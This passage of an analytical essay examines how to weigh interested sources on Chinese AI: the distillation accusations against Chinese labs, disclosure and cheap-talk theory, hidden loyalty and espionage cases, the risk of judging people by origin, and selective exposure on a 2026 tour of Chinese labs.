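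OpenAI complained eleven days before Anthropic did. In a memo to a House committee, quoted by The News International, it said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the memo accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs. OpenAI has its own servers, so its observation was separate from Anthropic's, but the two companies have much the same interests. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

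By then the list of accused labs had grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven, and in the same month the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six, listed in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

| Lab | Exchanges in Anthropic's September report | Period in 2026 | Accused by the US agencies |
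|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | yes |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | yes |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | yes |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | no |
| MiniMax | no figure | | yes |
| SenseTime | no figure | | no |
| StepFun | not accused | | yes |

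The counts can't be used to rank the labs because the periods they cover differ too much. Alibaba's total is about five times the 28.8 million that Anthropic gave senators for April to June, so either the traffic surged in the summer or Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba. The agencies list five of the same names as Anthropic and may have got some of them from the company, but they must have got StepFun's name from somewhere else.

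The claim that labs trained on Claude's answers used to be guesswork, but Anthropic now says it saw some of the later steps, because the labs used Claude for those too. According to the September report, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used the answers to train three versions of its Qwen models. Outside researchers offered weaker support. Joachim Schaeffer, who tested several models with colleagues, told The Stack there was "no proof" but that what they saw was consistent with distillation.

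A source's interest matters most for the claim about progress. Anthropic wrote in a February post that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and the agencies went further and called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. A company that wants tighter chip controls would probably say this whether distillation explained a tenth of China's progress or most of it. It can count requests but can't see how good a Chinese model would have been without them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither disclosure measures how much the practice matters to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic says its own experiments found large gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, which shows that distillation could explain much of the progress, not that it did.

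EconoTimes also reports Anthropic's October statement that new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data to collect. This allows a partial test of the claim that Chinese labs depended on Claude. If they did, their next models should fall further behind. They might still catch up by using stored answers or other American models, so a small gap in 2027 would be only moderate evidence against the claim.

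The accused companies mostly said little. TechInformed found that none of the three labs had responded publicly when Anthropic first accused them, and Alibaba did not answer a request from the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime as well, so Tian wasn't a neutral expert either.

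The fullest reply from inside a lab came in July, after President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology for its Kimi K3 model. Officials said the targets included Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic answer from Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot. Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so, Xian said, Moonshot must have trained "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS". This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot built K3 on Fable, although the lab could have added some examples late in training, but it doesn't address the claim that Moonshot collected answers from other Claude models. In Anthropic's September report, the great majority of the customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude over one ten-day period went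 to Opus, a different model. Kratsios's accusation was therefore more dramatic than the one Anthropic's own data supported, and easier to rebut.

China's government issued a broader denial. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports its position that Chinese AI had progressed independently. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that after the agencies' advisory, the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry had its own interest because it was defending national companies, and ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that the two governments had talks planned.

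The charge of a double standard has some force. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) found prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that the leading American labs founded, counts distillation as authorised if it happens inside a company or under an open model's permissive licence. This distinction is reasonable, but it also suits companies that keep their best models closed. Hypocrisy would make the American labs' complaint less sympathetic, but it would not change the likelihood ratio or make the complaint less likely to be true.

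A reader who started at 50 percent on all three claims could reasonably end up above 90 percent on the claim about traffic and somewhat lower on the one about training, at least for the labs with the largest counts. The accusers' word should hardly change the reader's belief about whether Chinese progress mainly depends on distillation.

### What an interested adviser can convey

In the examples so far, a source either made a claim or didn't. Advisers can usually also choose how strongly to put it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser knows a fact that a decision-maker doesn't. The adviser can say anything without penalty, nobody can check it, and both know that they want somewhat different decisions.

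Suppose an official needs to know how strong a foreign chip industry is on a scale from 0 to 1, where every value is equally likely. A chip supplier knows the answer but always wants the official to act as though it were 0.1 higher. The supplier can't usefully report an exact number. If the official believed it, the supplier would add 0.1; the official would learn to subtract 0.1, and the supplier would then add more. Only a crude report can be credible, with the supplier saying "weak" if the true value is below 0.3 and "strong" otherwise. The official then acts as though the value were 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. At exactly 0.3, the supplier wants the official to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport.

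As the supplier's interests move further from the official's, the supplier can convey less. Once the supplier wants the official to be off by a quarter of the scale or more, nothing the supplier says is informative. "Weak", which the supplier would rather not say, is more informative than "strong" because it narrows the answer to less than a third of the scale, while "strong" leaves more than two thirds open.

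Nvidia's comments on Chinese competition are a good example. In April 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Washington that China was "right behind us" and called Huawei one of the world's most formidable technology companies. In November he told a Financial Times conference that "China is going to win the AI race". Within hours Nvidia issued a milder statement saying China was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia wanted Washington to relax its export controls, which had just cost it $4.5 billion in unsold chips in a single quarter. A strong Huawei makes those controls look pointless, so Nvidia's unusual praise for a competitor may be less candid than it looks.

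Winning and being nanoseconds behind are literally different claims, but an official who knows Nvidia's interest should learn about the same from both, that Huawei isn't hopeless. Huang did offer some evidence in May 2025, when he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. But the controls banned Nvidia's best products from that market, so the drop is weak evidence of how good Huawei's chips are.

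An interested source can be more believable when it faces penalties for misleading people. Nvidia's annual reports to American regulators have listed Huawei as a competitor since early 2024, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits. Nvidia also has a reason to leave Huawei out, because shareholders would rather hear that it has no serious competition. The filing is therefore better evidence that Nvidia takes Huawei seriously than the speeches are, although it doesn't show how far behind Huawei is.

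### Statements against interest

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, disagreed with Nvidia's flattering view. In June 2025 he told the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that its individual chips were still a generation behind. Saying this doesn't help a chip seller win customers, so an unreliable seller would rarely say it, which makes it strong evidence in the Bovens and Hartmann model. American courts reason similarly. They normally exclude second-hand statements, but under Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence they admit one from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

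Ren had other audiences besides customers. The interview appeared while American and Chinese negotiators were in London, discussing export controls among other things. If Huawei seemed weak, Washington had less reason to tighten the controls. Two days later Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the American bureau in charge of them, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler also gained from a low estimate, because it suggested that his controls were working, so the agreement between these two opponents is less persuasive than it sounds. Both statements may well have been true, but they went against their speakers' interests less than they appeared to.

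An admission can also make a larger boast more believable. When DeepSeek released V4, it said that the model fell "marginally short" of the best closed American models by roughly three to six months, and that it beat every open competitor at some tasks, according to Tom's Hardware. V4's larger version cost $3.48 per million output tokens (fragments of text), against $25 to $30 for leading American models. A customer might well accept a few months' lag for a seventh of the price, so the admission could also help sell the model. It is still useful as a lower limit on the gap, since DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker count as statements against interest. By that standard, DeepSeek's admission does not support its claim to lead the open models.

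The same care applies to Liang Wenfeng's reported remark to investors that DeepSeek was desperately short of computing power. A founder asking for money to buy chips has a strong reason to mention such a weakness, even though most founders would hide it.

Chinese companies' claims to self-sufficiency serve their interests. Huawei wants to sell chips, DeepSeek depends on Huawei for supplies, and Beijing favours companies that use domestic hardware. On V4's release day, Huawei announced that the model worked across its full range of Ascend systems. This claim deserves a good deal of weight because DeepSeek published the model, so anybody with those systems can check it. But running a model on Huawei's chips is much easier than training one on them. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Ascend chips, but neither Huawei's announcement nor DeepSeek's remarks in the article establish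 this. An American official had also said that DeepSeek's upcoming model used banned Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's remark that V4 might become cheaper once Huawei made more chips is more believable than most of these claims, because DeepSeek was conceding that domestic supply was short.

Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek also said it trained V3 on naturally occurring web data and did not intentionally use text generated by OpenAI's models. An honest lab might qualify its denial this way because the web is full of ChatGPT's writing and no one can filter out all of it, but a lab with something to hide could use the same words. The denial also doesn't cover later DeepSeek models or text generated by Claude. In its February memo, OpenAI contradicted DeepSeek, stating that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers for distillation. Neither company published the records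 that would settle the matter.

### When silence is informative

DeepSeek named the chips it used to train V3 but not those it used for V4. Two 1981 papers independently explained why an omission like this can be revealing: Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. In both, a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it, and can keep quiet but can't lie.

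Suppose that quality runs from 1 to 10 and buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, about 5.5. Sellers with products rated 6 or higher will then prove their quality, because buyers would otherwise underrate them. Buyers realise that the remaining silent sellers have products rated 5 or lower, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 disclose too. This continues until only sellers of the worst product stay silent. Sceptical buyers can therefore treat silence as a sign of low quality, and sellers disclose nearly everything without any law requiring it.

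The argument suggests that DeepSeek did not train V4 entirely on Huawei's chips. A Chinese lab that had done so would have had a triumph to announce, and Huawei would have helped announce it. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI labs.

Inferring bad news from a source's silence assumes that disclosure does the source no harm. Describing a training cluster may help competitors, reveal a supplier or invite new sanctions. The inference also assumes that everybody in the audience wants to hear the same thing. News of a successful run on Huawei chips would please Beijing but might persuade Washington to restrict Huawei further, so even a lab with good news might prefer to say nothing. Finally, the audience must know that the source has the information. DeepSeek obviously knows which chips it used, but a visitor who says nothing about a lab's safety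 testing may not have asked.

Audiences often aren't sceptical enough about what a source leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to disclose their results. Senders with poor results frequently kept quiet, and receivers guessed that the hidden results were better than they were. Readers of an AI lab's technical report probably make the same mistake, since it's easier to judge what is on the page than to notice what is missing.

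The accused labs' silence in February is a much weaker signal than the missing chips. The theory applies to people who could prove good news if they had it, but a lab that had never distilled Claude would struggle to prove that without opening its training data to outsiders. Chinese companies also often ignore foreign reporters, and a lawyer would advise silence whether or not the client was guilty. If a guilty lab would keep quiet 80 percent of the time and an innocent one 70 percent, the likelihood ratio is about 1.14. A reader who was 50 percent sure of the accusation should then be about 53 percent sure.

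## How can hidden loyalty be weighed without judging people by origin?

Readers know that Nvidia sells chips, so they can allow for that when its chief executive praises Huawei. They can't allow for a hidden loyalty, an undisclosed obligation to a government, company or cause that directs what a source says. Without visible evidence, people often judge by surname or birthplace instead.

People use "loyalty" to mean sympathy, dependence on future access, pressure on relatives or colleagues, or covert direction. Each of these distorts testimony differently, so it helps for readers to specify which one they suspect.

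A sympathetic source is someone who likes a country or lab and believes what they say about it. An engineer who admires DeepSeek will probably describe its papers accurately, but may blame thin safety testing on a lack of staff where a critic would blame indifference. The bias mainly affects interpretation and usually shows in the source's other writing, so a reader can keep the facts and discount the explanation.

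Sources who depend on future access mislead mainly by omission. A dialogue organiser, or an American journalist who wants another interview at OpenAI, can leave out whatever would embarrass the host without writing anything false. What they do report is still useful, but their silence about a problem is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

Pressure can also make sources go silent, usually on particular subjects, or sometimes suddenly change their minds. Olsen (2022), who then ran the US Justice Department's National Security Division, described an alleged case in *Countering Nation-State Threats*, in which people working for China's government threatened a man's daughter over social media, then brought his elderly father from China to warn him that the family would be harmed unless he returned. The same kind of threat could make a researcher withdraw a remark. American companies have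 used financial pressure instead. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sources under pressure may want to tell the truth and may do so in private. They are also often victims. Chubb (2023), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argued that Beijing's interference overseas has most demonstrably affected civil liberties and human rights.

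A source under covert direction hides the fact that someone else chooses what they say. This is the only one of the four that fully fits the definition of hidden loyalty, and it is the hardest to detect. A directed source may report accurately for months to earn trust, or criticise their real employer to seem independent. Companies can do this too, for example by paying a consultant who briefs officials as a neutral expert.

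### The China Reform Forum

The best-documented reason to worry about covert direction is in *Spies and Lies* (2022), by the Australian analyst Alex Joske. He concluded that the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, had always run the China Reform Forum, a Beijing think tank that presented itself as reform-minded and close to the country's leaders. He told Kuo (2023), in *‘Spies and Lies’*, that undercover officers served as the forum's leaders and scholars and offered to arrange meetings with Chinese leaders for foreign visitors. The American embassy treated many of these officers as sources and quoted them in dozens of cables. Joske said the same officers were running agents in the United States and trying to blackmail or corrupt some of the scholars they met.

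The officers told visitors that China would rise peacefully and eventually become a democracy. Zheng Bijian, a senior propaganda official and the Forum's figurehead, made "peaceful rise" famous in a November 2003 speech, and Henry Kissinger called it a "quasi-official policy statement".

Joske drew on memoirs, old court cases, interviews with retired intelligence officers and a lot of internet research. The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China's Peaceful Rise* singles out the address that the Forum gave in government registration records, which two magazines and two front groups controlled by an MSS bureau had also used. The shared address is modest evidence alone, since unrelated organisations can share a building, but it supports what Joske found out about the people.

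One of those people was Ding Huisong, the Forum's vice president and, according to Joske, a career MSS officer. Joske told Lee, in *How China's state security controls its narrative in the West*, that Ding had assured American diplomats that China would inevitably move towards democracy and would have to reckon with the Tiananmen massacre. A Chinese insider who says such things to Americans appears to be taking a serious risk, which makes him sound sincere. But Ding kept his job after WikiLeaks published the embassy's cables, and Joske inferred that he had been playing a part. That is more likely than his superiors ignoring an embarrassing leak, especially as other officers talked the same way. Ding's candour, like Ren Zhengfei's modesty about Huawei's chips, probably went against his interests less than it seemed to.

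Reviewers mostly accepted that the MSS had infiltrated these exchanges but disputed how much difference it made. Ku (2023), in *How China’s Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, thought Joske was "on solid ground" about the infiltration, but argued that American officials wanted to engage with China anyway. China's visible behaviour also fitted the message. In the early 2000s, China was not actively pressing its claims in the South China Sea and had not begun regularly intruding into Japanese-controlled waters around disputed islands.

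Brown (2022), in *China's greatest enemy*, was more critical, arguing that Joske had neglected a real debate about political reform inside the Communist Party in the 1980s and had never shown that the operation worked. American and other diplomats objected to "peaceful rise", and Beijing had to change it to "peaceful development". Brown, who had worked on China for 25 years, remembered its influence campaigns of that decade as chaotic and clumsy. He also noted that critics accuse Joske's former employer, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, of sometimes producing analysis to suit its hawkish government funders. This is a reason to give less weight to Joske's opinion of how large the threat is, but not to the address in the registration records.

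Joske therefore has a strong case that state security ran the Forum and a much weaker one that the Forum changed American policy. Who ran the Forum matters even if it didn't change policy. Glaser and Medeiros, two American specialists on Chinese foreign policy, had earlier treated "peaceful rise" as an example of how ideas can reach China's leaders from outside the central bureaucracy. If Joske is right about the Forum, a body inside the state promoted the idea, and careful scholars had misjudged where it came from.

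### Convictions and accusations in 2026

The firmest recent case is Thomas Weir Pauken II, an American journalist whom screening by nationality would have missed. Magnier (2026), in *US citizen and journalist charged with acting as Chinese agent*, reported court documents stating that Pauken had worked under Chinese officials' "direction and control" for at least seven years. He pleaded guilty on 4 June to acting as an agent of China without notifying the attorney general, according to Fox News (*American citizen pleads guilty to spying for Chinese intelligence in US*, 2026).

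The case against Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, is still only an accusation. The Justice Department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) announced on 1 December that a grand jury had charged Jin with acting as an unregistered agent and lying to federal agents. CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S* reports that prosecutors allege Jin repeatedly visited the United States to collect intelligence while claiming to work for a Beijing think tank. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese national charged with acting as unregistered foreign agent in US* adds that the MSS allegedly directed this work from 2022 until September 2026. The allegations resemble Joske's account of the Forum. But grand juries normally hear only the prosecution's side and need only probable cause, so the indictment deserves far less weight than Pauken's plea.

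Neither case appears to involve AI. The clearest conviction that does is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found him guilty of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. The charges concerned files he took, not anything he told people about the company.

The accusations closest to testimony about AI are much vaguer. In *AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning*, published on a small news site, Mills (2026) reported that in September the Trump administration threatened "criminal liability" for critics of AI and data centres whose activities it judged to further foreign propaganda. Senator Tom Cotton and House Republicans had opened investigations into alleged Chinese influence on the opposition to data centres, but opening an investigation does not show that the influence existed. Even proof that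 foreign money had paid for a protest would not make the protesters' figures for a data centre's water use less accurate.

There seems to be no public conviction from 2025 or 2026 of anyone who secretly worked for a government while informing foreigners about AI labs. This is only weak evidence that such people are rare. Joske, quoted by The National Interest, thinks influence operations almost never lead to prosecutions, so an ambitious counter-intelligence officer would be stupid to spend a career on them.

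### The China Initiative and the opposite mistake

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against espionage, technology theft and other threats from China's government. The department also used it to prosecute scientists for allegedly hiding Chinese ties from the agencies that funded their research.

Freedom House lists the case of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber as a notable conviction. A jury convicted him of tax offences and of making false statements about paid work for a Chinese university, but prosecutors never charged him with spying. Other cases failed for lack of evidence, including those against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. Tao borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars from relatives and members of his church to pay his lawyers. Three years after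 the police came, Chen said that his wife's cries in her sleep still woke him.

Some statistical evidence suggests bias in espionage cases more broadly. The lawyer Andrew Kim studied economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. MIT Technology Review reported his finding that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted. If prosecutors had required equally strong evidence against everyone, conviction rates should have been similar, so the gap suggests that they charged Chinese defendants on weaker evidence. But the gap could have other causes. For example, defendants who stay abroad never stand trial, which can lower a group's conviction rate even when the evidence is strong. The Committee also has an interest in the result, but others can check the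 count against public court records.

Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022. He maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but conceded that grouping cases under the initiative's name had fed a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also warned that losing the trust of these people's communities could damage national security. Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government’s controversial ‘China Initiative’ fails* reported that an attempt in Congress to revive the programme failed almost four years later.

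Governments sometimes drop charges for reasons other than innocence, so a collapsed case doesn't always mean that the accused was innocent. *U.S. Prosecution of Chinese Scientists May Have Been Abandoned in Negotiations* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, describes three Chinese scientists at the University of Michigan who faced charges over smuggled biological samples. The United States let them go home, and their lawyers alleged that it had negotiated this with Beijing. An analyst who later heard from one of them about Chinese research would learn little about that scientist's loyalty from the outcome of the case.

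The British philosopher Miranda Fricker described the wider problem in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She used "testimonial injustice" to mean giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of a prejudice about their identity. One of her examples is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury can't bring itself to believe a Black defendant despite good evidence that he is telling the truth. Fricker argued that this wrongs people as knowers, in addition to any other harm it does them. An innocent mistake about someone's reliability doesn't count, because prejudice, in her sense, resists correction by evidence.

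Suppose two engineers who had the same access leave an American lab, and both report that it has cut back its safety testing. If a congressional aide believes the one born in Ohio but suspects that someone sent the one born in Wuhan, that is testimonial injustice. It is also testimonial injustice if a Beijing official assumes that ten years in California have biased a returning researcher, and so refuses to believe her when she says an American lab takes safety seriously. Both listeners also lose information, often from someone who knows the language and the people better than most.

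### The arithmetic of suspicion

A sceptic might argue that origin must count for something as evidence, because intelligence services do recruit people with family ties. We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much. Suppose 1 percent of the people who carry news about a foreign country's AI are covert agents of its government. Then out of 10,000 intermediaries, 100 are agents and 9,900 are honest.

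Suppose that 80 percent of the agents have family in the country, and so do 70 percent of the honest intermediaries, since people with relatives there are more likely to speak the language and follow the news. That makes 80 agents and 6,930 honest people with family there. Learning that a source has family there raises the chance that they are an agent from 1 percent to 80 ÷ 7,010, or about 1.1 percent. An editor who rejected everyone with such ties would lose 6,930 honest sources and still miss 20 agents.

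A concealed payment from the foreign government is much stronger evidence. If half of the agents and 2 percent of the honest intermediaries have received one, that makes 50 agents and 198 honest people, so the probability that someone with such a payment is an agent rises to 50 ÷ 248, or about 20 percent. The table adds two intermediate cases, and all the percentages are invented.

| Fact about the source | Share of agents | Share of honest intermediaries | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being an agent |
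|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family in the country | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| A foreign grant left off a form | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| Membership of a friendship association that the foreign government runs | 40% | 10% | 4 | 3.9% |
| A concealed payment from that government | 50% | 2% | 25 | 20% |

The result for family depends on the comparison group. If only 20 percent of honest intermediaries had relatives in the country, the ratio would be 4 and the probability about 4 percent. The sceptic would then be right that origin carries some information, but suspicion would still be mistaken about 96 times in 100. Chinese speakers are common among people who work on Chinese AI, so the ratio for that group is probably much closer to 1.

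The 1 percent starting point matters more. Ku proposed a substantial "MSS discount" on the reliability of most Chinese interlocutors. A starting figure of 10 percent might be reasonable for staff of a Beijing think tank that offers foreigners meetings with leaders, and a concealed payment would then raise it to 74 percent. But the higher starting figure comes from the person's role, and nothing in Joske's evidence justifies applying it to a Chinese machine-learning student in Toronto. Joske told Lee that he had started from the ministry's structure and front organisations rather than from Chinese people overseas.

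### What to look for, and what to do with the answer

An act is informative about hidden loyalty if honest people seldom do it. Examples include hiding a payment behind a false invoice, lying about one's employer when asked directly, offering a scholar money for private reports on colleagues, and giving different audiences incompatible accounts of who paid for a trip. Forgetting to list a grant is much less informative because busy academics often do it, and the China Initiative's failed cases show the danger of treating paperwork errors as espionage. Foreign-agent registers can help establish whether somebody declared a relationship.

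Membership in a politically linked organization is a reason to ask about a person's money and instructions before relying on them, but it doesn't prove hidden loyalty. In *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*, Joske (2023) told a US congressional commission that Chinese intelligence officers use the "united front", the Communist Party's network for winning over people outside the party, as cover and to find recruits. He warned that activities that look innocuous can hide covert work. But one united front body, the China Overseas Friendship Association, has had hundreds of overseas members, most of whom presumably joined for business or prestige.

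A source's opinions, favorable or critical, are a poor guide to hidden loyalty. Plenty of honest people admire Chinese labs, while the officers at the China Reform Forum posed as critics of their own system. Readers can ask whether the same fact would bother them in a source from their own country. Having a grandmother in Hangzhou should not count against a source, but secret pay from a lab would be a concern whoever received it.

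Even a well-founded suspicion of hidden loyalty should affect some claims much more than others. Suppose a consultant reports that a Chinese lab's new safety team does serious work. An honest consultant would say this with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, while an agent for Beijing would say it with probability 0.95 either way. A reader who began at 50 percent should move to 85 percent if the chance that the consultant is an agent is 1 percent, and to 71 percent if it is 20 percent, so the greater suspicion removes much of the report's value but not all of it.

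The consultant might instead report that the safety team exists only on paper. An agent would rarely say this, perhaps 5 percent of the time whether or not it was true. If the honest consultant's probabilities are unchanged, the reader should put the chance that the report is true at 86 percent at the lower level of suspicion and 84 percent at the higher one. The payment hardly matters here, unless the reader suspects that the consultant is criticising the lab to look independent, as Ding did with his remarks about Tiananmen.

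Agents also need to be right fairly often, or people will stop listening to them. Katrina Leung was an FBI informant for many years while, according to Joske, actually working for the MSS. She could hardly have lasted so long if everything she reported had been false. She later pleaded guilty to a false statement and a tax offence, but no court convicted her of espionage. The Forum's officers did have unusual connections in Beijing. If American diplomats had known who employed Ding, they could still have checked his claims about appointments and meetings, and learned from the rest what state security wanted Washington to believe.

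## What do visitors and insiders not get to see?

A visitor with no hidden loyalty and an excellent memory can still form a false picture of a lab, because somebody else chose what to show them. This is selective exposure, a gap between what a source saw and what is typical. Testing the visitor's honesty won't reveal the gap, because an honest visitor who was shown an untypical lab will describe it sincerely.

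Suppose a country has 40 AI labs, and 10 of them employ safety staff, meaning people who test whether models behave dangerously. A delegation asks to visit all 40. Each lab with safety staff has a 60% chance of agreeing, because these labs like to show them off, while each of the others has a 10% chance. On average, the delegation gets into 6 labs with safety staff and 3 without. It therefore finds safety staff at two thirds of the labs it visits, although only a quarter of all the labs have them.

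The general rule resembles the one for updating on a report:

> odds among visited labs = true odds × (acceptance rate of labs with safety staff ÷ acceptance rate of labs without)

Here the true odds are 1 to 3 and the ratio of acceptance rates is 6, so the delegation sees odds of 2 to 1. A reader can also use the rule to work out the true share from the observed one. If the ratio were only 2, the same 6 out of 9 would imply a true share of one half. Outsiders rarely know the ratio, but anyone who repeats "two thirds of labs have safety staff" is assuming it is 1.

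Sending more delegations doesn't help if the same labs keep agreeing to visits, but counting the refusals does. Because 31 of the 40 labs declined, the visits alone show only that between 6 and 37 of the 40 (15 to 93 percent) have safety staff. A refusal is also mild evidence that a lab has no safety staff, since only 4 of the 31 labs that declined (13 percent) have any. Travellers seldom publish a list of the labs that turned them down.

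Hosts also choose which staff their visitors meet. If a lab of 300 people has 6 who work on safety, and includes 2 of them among the 8 staff it sends to a meeting, one in four of the staff the visitors meet will work on safety, compared with one in fifty across the lab.

### One tour, at least ten articles

Nathan Lambert, Kevin Xu and Alex Colville toured China's labs together, from 26 April to 4 May according to the title of Xu's article. Xu linked to Lambert's account in Interconnected, and Colville thanked both men in Lingua Sinica. The group, which also included Matt White and Afra Wang, went to Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Wang (2026) writes in *Mandate of AI* of being the only member who had grown up in China. The tour led to at least ten articles, including Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*.

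Even if five of these articles agree, that is good evidence of what the hosts said but much weaker evidence that it was true. The writers often sat in the same rooms, so if a host exaggerated, several of them heard the same exaggeration.

Xu estimated that he talked to researchers from about 85 percent of China's leading labs. If so, refusals distorted the picture much less than in the invented example, although his list doesn't include Tencent, Baidu or Huawei, which all build models. Most of the selection happened inside the companies. Colville wrote that the group generally met just a few people at each company and couldn't tell whether they were representative.

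In an interview with Shao, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert said that companies agreed to the visits because they were trying to appeal to Western audiences. They put two to four communications or operations staff in the room, and more at Alibaba, and some researchers had their managers beside them. He said that an American company would do the same. The organiser, Caithrin Rintoul of SAIL Media, had spent a few months arranging the visits through his own contacts and Lambert's.

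The hosts also had their own reasons for taking part. Colville quoted a Beijing News story in which someone the group had met, speaking anonymously, called the exchange "a good opportunity to spread the influence" of Chinese models overseas and hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would notice them.

After stopping at Alibaba's Beijing campus on the way from the airport, Lambert visited five companies and Tsinghua University in 36 hours, and he left before the group reached MiniMax in Shanghai. Some meetings took place in large conference rooms, others over pizza or in hotel lobbies. In a comment on Interconnects, Lambert said 30 percent of the group spoke Mandarin.

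All three writers named Alibaba, Moonshot, Xiaomi, Z.ai and 01.ai among their hosts. The table shows where their accounts differ.

| | Lambert, Interconnects | Xu, Interconnected | Colville, Lingua Sinica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other hosts named | Ant, Meituan, Tsinghua | Ant, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, RWKV, Tsinghua | DeepSeek, MiniMax, ModelScope, two robot makers |
| Can readers trace findings to a lab? | Sometimes | Rarely, by design | Sometimes |
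| Limits the author admits | Knew little about China; heard too little to judge the scale of government help | Did not press hosts about smuggled chips | Hosts wanted to impress; sensitive questions didn't suit the meetings |

Accounts of the group's access to DeepSeek seem to conflict. Lambert told Shao that the group got every lab on the days it wanted "except for DeepSeek", yet Xu and Colville both listed it. White, who had known the team since the previous year, met some of its staff over dinner in Beijing and others over coffee in Hangzhou. Probably some DeepSeek staff met travellers informally, but the company declined to host the kind of visit that the other labs did. When a visitor says they "met DeepSeek", it's worth asking whether they mean an informal meeting or a hosted visit.

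### Where the travellers disagree

Lambert, Xu and Colville all found labs short of computing power and researchers with little interest in the long-term risks of AI. Explanations for the lack of interest differ. Lambert first put it down to humility and then to upbringing. Xu said that ordinary researchers in China have few ways to influence policy, so worrying about it would be a waste of energy. Researchers at Moonshot told Colville that they had too little computing power to need to study the dangers of superintelligence. Wang argued that the state has reserved such questions for itself. The travellers' shared observation is fairly solid, but each explanation is only a hypothesis.

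Their accounts differed on other points. White visited one lab on a holiday weekend, counted perhaps six engineers, and called the long hours of Chinese researchers a myth, though he admitted that an empty office is a poor measure. Xu wrote that some of the people they met worked overtime through a national holiday and probably slept on cots in the hallway. White also reported that Chinese talent was increasingly staying home, while a founder told Wang that "the best talents are still running away from China". One tour couldn't settle either question, but the disagreements show that the travellers weren't just copying one another, and they are a reason not to rely on the first account one reads.

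Visitors may see friendly relations between labs because their hosts chose to show them. Lambert wrote that in many off-the-record conversations he heard nothing but respect for competitors. In a comment under his article on Interconnects, someone who claimed to work at one of the labs said that tribalism between them was real and that people probably "did not want to show it to a visitor". Anybody could have written that comment, but it is more plausible because White heard of two teams inside one company that refused to share interim results, each wanting to win the next internal demonstration.

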